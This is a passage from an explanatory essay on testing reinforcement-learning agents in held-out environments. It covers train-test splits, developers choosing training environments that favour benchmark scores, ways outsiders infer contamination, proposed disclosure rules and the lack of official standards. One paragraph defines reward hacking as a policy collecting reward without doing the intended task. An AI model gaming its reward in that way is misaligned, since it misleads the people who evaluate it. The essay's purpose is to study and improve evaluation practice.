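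They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments. The model had already been through over 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and had stopped improving. Its average over six public benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing time. The comparison is fairly convincing because both versions started from the same model, so any contamination in that model affected both.

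It doesn't follow that a split has become unnecessary, and Zeng and colleagues don't claim this. They could demonstrate the benefit of breadth only because they had kept 50 environments out of training. Those 50 also came from the same designers and the same sorts of source as the rest, many of them programming contests, so they test whether breadth helps with more environments of that kind. For a claim about all such environments, the sample is 50 and not the 2,500 problems inside them. By Hoeffding's inequality, 50 environments give a margin of up to 0.19, where 2,500 independent ones would give 0.03. (Comparing training sets on the same 50 is more precise than that, because a hard environment is hard for all of them.)

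The usual reply concerns how developers choose their environments. Sutskever told Patel that developers have an enormous variety to choose from and "take inspiration from the evals", the tests on which they will report results. He said they want the model to look good at release, so they ask what training would help. He thinks this happens inadvertently and, together with poor generalisation, could explain why models do so much better on tests than in practice. Patel said "the real reward hacking is the human researchers", using a term that normally means a policy finds a way to collect reward without doing the intended task.

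Choosing training environments to raise benchmark scores is a form of what Whiteson and colleagues call environment overfitting, with the list of environments as one more setting that designers can tune. Sutskever describes the practice as an impression from inside the field and gives no measurements. Xi and colleagues' results show how much the choice can affect a score. After training in a single other environment, their 7B model scored between 10.25 and 47.07 in WebShop, depending on the training environment. A developer who wanted a good WebShop score could train the model in SearchQA and truthfully report that it had never trained in WebShop. Training in hundreds of environments chosen this way would be broad, but it would favor the skills that the benchmarks test.

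Training on a wider range of environments can make a better agent, but checking whether it has requires environments that played no part in choosing the training set. Researchers keep validation levels apart from test levels for the same reason.

### What developers disclose

Academic groups generally name the environments they trained in. Xi and colleagues list five, Liu and colleagues list four, and Zeng and colleagues have published their code. A reader can therefore check whether an environment was used in reinforcement learning, but not whether the underlying model's earlier training included it.

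Outsiders have had to infer what commercial models were trained on from what the models write. ARC Prize inferred from the way Gemini numbered colours that it had trained on ARC Prize's puzzles. Wu and colleagues inferred Qwen's exposure from the sentences it completed, and OpenAI questioned its competitors' models about old software repairs. Even OpenAI's evidence about its own model, GPT-5.2, comes from the model's answers and reasoning. The audit doesn't list the environments GPT-5.2 trained in or mention whether the company held any out for testing.

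Developers have a commercial reason not to publish a list of their training environments, and publishing the held-out environments would spoil them as tests. Without publishing either, a developer could reserve a random tenth of its environments before training began and report the model's average score on both groups, before and after reinforcement learning. Readers would learn whether the improvement extends to other environments of the same general kind. If the developer also stated which public benchmarks its staff had consulted when they built or bought environments, readers would know which scores to discount. An outside auditor with access to the full list could check both statements and look for training environments that closely resemble a benchmark, such as an online shop when the benchmark also uses one.

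None of this would reveal what data a model was pre-trained on. The Qwen models were trained on as many as 36 trillion tokens, and Wu and colleagues note how difficult it is to remove every benchmark problem from a dataset that large. Even a complete list of reinforcement-learning environments would therefore not make the MATH-500 scores any less doubtful.

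## Why there is no common protocol

Most researchers who study generalisation in reinforcement learning accept that an agent should be scored in environments it didn't train in. But they choose their own training levels, training length, number of runs and rules for what the agent may do during the test, so held-out scores from different papers are often not comparable.

Nobody seems to have counted how many recent papers use a train-test split. For *Position* (2024), a critique of how the field uses benchmarks, Jordan, White and colleagues reviewed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They found that 131 compared at least two methods on one or more environments, but didn't record whether the agents had trained in those environments. Keshari checked twelve projects for held-out levels and found them in eleven, but all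 twelve used Procgen, which was built to test generalisation, so the share across the field is probably much lower.

### Many kinds of generalisation

Kirk and colleagues blame part of the confusion on treating generalisation as one problem when it is a class of problems. A robot that must handle new lighting needs different test levels from one that must handle heavier loads. A method that helps with one kind of change may hurt with another. Training with randomly altered colours should help if the test changes the colour scheme, but it could hurt in a game like Heist, where a key's colour shows which lock it opens. Farebrother and colleagues found that regularisation raised DQN's scores in new variants of Freeway but lowered them in Breakout.

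Even a single environment allows many different tests. For each feature that an experimenter controls, such as friction, the agent can train on one value, several values or the full range, and the test values can lie inside or outside what it trained on. Nothing lies outside the full range, so there are five combinations per feature, and an environment with three features has 5³ = 125. The experimenter also has to decide how many levels to use. In 2021, Kirk and colleagues listed 52 environments, ten of which weren't designed for zero-shot tests. They warn that researchers who test methods under subtly different protocols may unintentionally favour one method.

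The variety of problems explains only part of the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found four separate benchmarks that add visual changes to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. All four test whether a policy that learns from images can ignore visual distractions, so they could in principle have been one benchmark.

Some people who use reinforcement learning have nothing to hold out. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an algorithm that will control one physical system, and suggests that its developer could collect simulators that resemble the system and tune the algorithm on those, much as supervised learning uses cross-validation. But this isn't standard practice, and nobody knows what biases it would introduce.

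### Old scores and the cost of new ones

A researcher with a new method has to show that it beats earlier ones, and many of the earlier scores come from agents tested in their training environment. Anyone who adopts a stricter test must either rerun the earlier methods under it or give up the comparison. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues name the burden of rerunning old methods as one reason researchers compare Atari scores obtained under different rules. The first researcher to switch has to do the reruns, while later ones can reuse the new scores, so there is little incentive to go first.

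Limited computing power also leads researchers to use different protocols. Castro lists Atari experiments with training lengths of 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million and 200 million frames, a 500-fold range. He thinks researchers chose most of these lengths to fit their computing power and some arbitrarily. Researchers also save time by using only some of the games, and the subsets differ.

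The computing time required also discourages more thorough tests. A researcher who wants to find out how many levels an agent needs has to train again for each pool size. Testing five pool sizes, with ten runs of all 16 Procgen games in the easy setting, would take about 100 days on one graphics processor. Kirk and colleagues recommend measuring how many levels an agent needs, but acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation.

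Results may be inconclusive even with a well-designed split if there are too few runs. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* used separate training, validation and test environments, and its method had a higher mean return than plain PPO on every task. However, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, which lowered the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.00625. The study attributes this largely to the use of only five runs.

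Five runs per method could never have reached the significance threshold with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the scores. If two methods are equally good, all 252 ways of dividing ten ranked scores into two groups of five are equally likely. Even if all five runs of one method beat all five of the other, the two-sided p-value would be 2/252, or about 0.008. With six runs each, the smallest possible p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002, which is below the threshold.

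### No neutral keeper

Reinforcement learning has had contests instead of shared tests like the ones DARPA provided for supervised learning. The organisers of the Sonic and Procgen contests each kept a test secret for a single competition. ARC Prize has run its hidden games for longer, but most academic researchers can't use them, and it accepts donations from companies it tests.

The people who build a benchmark usually write its rules and publish its test. A recent example is *EBench* (2026), which has 26 tasks for robots that move around and handle objects. It has 130 validation episodes under familiar conditions, 154 with unfamiliar objects, and 510 test episodes. The test episodes use scenes, objects and instructions from a separate pool, so a robot's policy can't have trained on them. But the designers released the test episodes with everything else, so only self-restraint keeps developers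 from tuning to them.

A neutral party holding the test environments would help most with this kind of tuning. Researchers can agree on a split without one, as Procgen's users mostly do.

### Should the agent learn during the test?

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent may keep learning on the test levels. Kirk and colleagues restrict their survey to zero-shot tests, which don't allow it. They expect many real users can relax this rule, for example by collecting some data where the agent will work. They still think zero-shot tests are worthwhile, because a policy that does well without further training is a good base for whatever adaptation a particular use permits. In some uses, such as self-driving cars, the first attempt also matters most because mistakes made while learning can cause crashes.

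A zero-shot test leaves out much of what people mean by learning. Someone who has played one platform game may fail at the first level of another and still master it sooner than a beginner would. Kirk and colleagues themselves recommend work on *continual reinforcement learning*, in which the agent keeps adapting as its environment changes, because they expect deployed systems to face such conditions. They also say it has too few good benchmarks. Whiteson and colleagues' helicopters had to learn about the wind during the test, because they could not have learned that day's wind from earlier training.

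The coloured corridors show how much the answer can change a score. An agent that has memorised its ten training corridors guesses at each junction of a new one. It remembers its wrong guesses and may retry the same corridor, so it learns one correct turn from each failure and fails at most four times, or twice on average.

| Attempts allowed | Mean return of the memoriser | Mean return of a policy that turns towards the goal |
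|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The test clearly separates the memoriser from the policy that learned the general rule when each gets a single attempt, but hardly does when each gets 100, because the average then mostly reflects what the agent learned during the test. JERK, the script that ignores the screen, did well in the Sonic benchmark for the same reason. Zero-shot tests are therefore better for detecting memorisation, and adaptive tests are better for measuring how fast an agent learns. An experimenter can measure both in one experiment by reporting the return on the first attempt separately from the later ones.

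It isn't always clear what counts as learning during a test. Kirk and colleagues define the zero-shot objective as the return within a single episode and don't restrict how the agent earns it. They classify PAD as zero-shot even though it updates part of its network during the test episode, using a training signal that needs no reward. RL², which Packer and colleagues tested, leaves its network unchanged but carries its memory from one episode into the next. Readers can't tell from the term "zero-shot" alone which of these a paper allowed. What is allowed can decide the result for language-model agents, as it did when a change of harness let GPT-6 Astra keep more of its earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3.

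*Physical AI* recommends that every protocol specify which of four things the agent may do during the test: access demonstrations, explore, update its memory, and change its parameters. Some robots retrieve stored data during the test to adjust their policy, and the survey argues that this data should count towards the robot's test budget. These rules would let readers see which kind of test was used, though they don't settle which kind is better.

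### What became of earlier proposals

Researchers have proposed standards several times. The parts that lasted were mostly the ones that someone built into shared software.

For Atari, Google built sticky actions into its Dopamine software. Random delays of up to 30 frames at the start of an episode remain the default in most code libraries, despite Machado and colleagues' criticism. Their advice to choose settings on games not used for testing was less widely adopted, because each researcher has to decide to follow it. The decline that Castro describes had begun by 2017, when some researchers were already choosing settings on the whole suite, or even separately for each game.

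Procgen's designers built the train-test split into the code, and nearly all the projects that Keshari audited use it. The projects differ on choices the code leaves to the user, such as when to measure the test score. Six of the eleven projects with held-out levels report a running average over episodes played during training, so the score covers several versions of the policy. The other five test a fixed policy. Kirk and colleagues hoped that benchmarks like Procgen would become the standard for all reinforcement learning, but Procgen is still used mainly for research on generalisation.

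*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) repeats the reporting advice that came with MiniHack. Researchers should test all methods under the same conditions and report the median of at least five training runs. To measure generalisation, they should train on a limited number of level seeds, then test on held-out seeds or on the full range. The advice doesn't fix the number of training levels, so two papers can follow it and still have very different generalisation gaps. Kirk and colleagues found that MiniHack users outside generalisation research commonly train on all but a few held-out levels.

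*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, a documentation template from 2022, calls for exhaustive details of the environment in which developers evaluated a system, but doesn't require it to differ from the training environment. Its example of a game-playing system includes the justification that "the simulator is reality so evaluation is matched to training". This is a fair defence if the system will only ever play that game, but the example also shows that a developer can complete the form without any held-out test.

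Castro's 2025 proposal and Keshari's 2026 proposal are too recent to judge by their adoption. Keshari asks researchers to report the score of random play, to test a fixed policy, and to choose their statistical tests before the analysis.

The table compares five of these protocols. "Open" means that the researcher decides.

| | Atari advice | Procgen, easy | MiniHack advice | Castro | Keshari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
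| Training levels | The game itself | 200 | A limited number, size open | Open | Open (200 used) |
| Test levels | The same game | Full range | Held-out levels or full range | Games not used for tuning | Same fixed draws for every policy |
| Validation | Separate games for tuning | Open | Open | Separate games for tuning | Open |
| Action rule | As in training | Open (code samples) | Open | Open | Must be stated, same for both sets |
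| Learning at test | Yes, scored while training | No | Open | Open | No, fixed policy |
| Training runs | Open (5 to 24 used) | Open (3 used) | At least 5, median reported | Open | Open (3 to 9 per network used) |

None of the five protocols sets aside validation levels within a game, although *EBench* does this for its robot tasks. Only MiniHack's advice gives a minimum number of runs, which is five. Researchers can fill in most of the open choices without contradicting another protocol, so one experiment could use Procgen's split, Keshari's rules for the test and MiniHack's minimum. The exception is learning during the test, for which the Atari advice and Keshari's rules call for different measurements.

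### Official standards

Neither ISO, the international standards organisation, nor the European aviation and space bodies appear to have issued an official standard for held-out testing in reinforcement learning.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (ISO, 2025) applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems. Testers use it to choose methods according to a system's risks. Its published summary doesn't mention reinforcement learning, and neither does that of an older report on AI testing, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (ISO, 2020). The older report covers black-box testing, which looks only at a system's behaviour, and white-box testing of neural networks. The white-box methods include *neuron coverage*, a measure of how many of a network's units a set of tests activates. A network that has memorised its training levels could score well on this measure, because the score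 doesn't depend on whether the tests are new to the network.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024) covers only supervised and unsupervised learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes the guidance in its *Concept Paper* as not yet definitive and as covering an initial set of machine learning techniques, with more to follow. One of the guidance's main concerns is whether the datasets used to train and check a system are complete and representative. For reinforcement learning, a regulator would have to ask the same about environments, since the agent produces its own data.

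ISO charges for the full texts of its standards, and the summaries may omit a relevant clause. Guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, and from medical regulators could also differ. For now, a developer who wants to show a European aviation or space authority that a policy hasn't memorised its simulator has no obvious official test to follow.

### The case against a single standard

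One objection to a common protocol is that researchers would overfit to it, as they can to any public test. Castro also points out that once gains on a benchmark become hard to achieve, researchers have an incentive to switch to one where progress is easier to show. A standard could therefore stop being useful just as it became widely adopted.

The other objection is that a standard would narrow research. Of the 144 papers that Jordan and colleagues surveyed, 131 compared methods on benchmarks, but only 51 contained an experiment designed to explain how an algorithm works. If reviewers demanded a standard test, that imbalance could get worse. Some of the most informative experiments on memorisation would also have failed to meet any likely standard for comparing algorithms, including the one in which Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on mazes with random rewards.

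Even without an official standard, researchers mostly use the same few environments. In imitation learning, a neighbouring field in which agents learn from demonstrations, *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) found that six of 66 environments accounted for more than 80% of all uses, while 42 appeared only once. The popular ones include CartPole, MountainCar and HalfCheetah, which are old and mostly simple. The survey attributes this to researchers and reviewers focusing on metrics and neglecting protocols. So the lack of a standard hasn't preserved variety, and it has left few results to compare with scores from the 42 rarely used environments.

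A standard could also specify the procedure and let researchers choose the environments. It might require separate levels for training, validation and testing, a minimum number of runs, and a statement of what the agent may do during the test. Designers can tune an algorithm to CoinRun, but they probably couldn't overfit to a rule that the final test levels must be new. If the standard applied only to claims that one algorithm generalises better than another, it also wouldn't restrict experiments like the random-reward mazes.

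Procedural rules alone wouldn't make scores comparable, because the gap between training and test scores also depends on the number of training levels, so each benchmark would still need its own fixed settings, as Procgen has. Where a benchmark allows several protocols, Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state which one they used.
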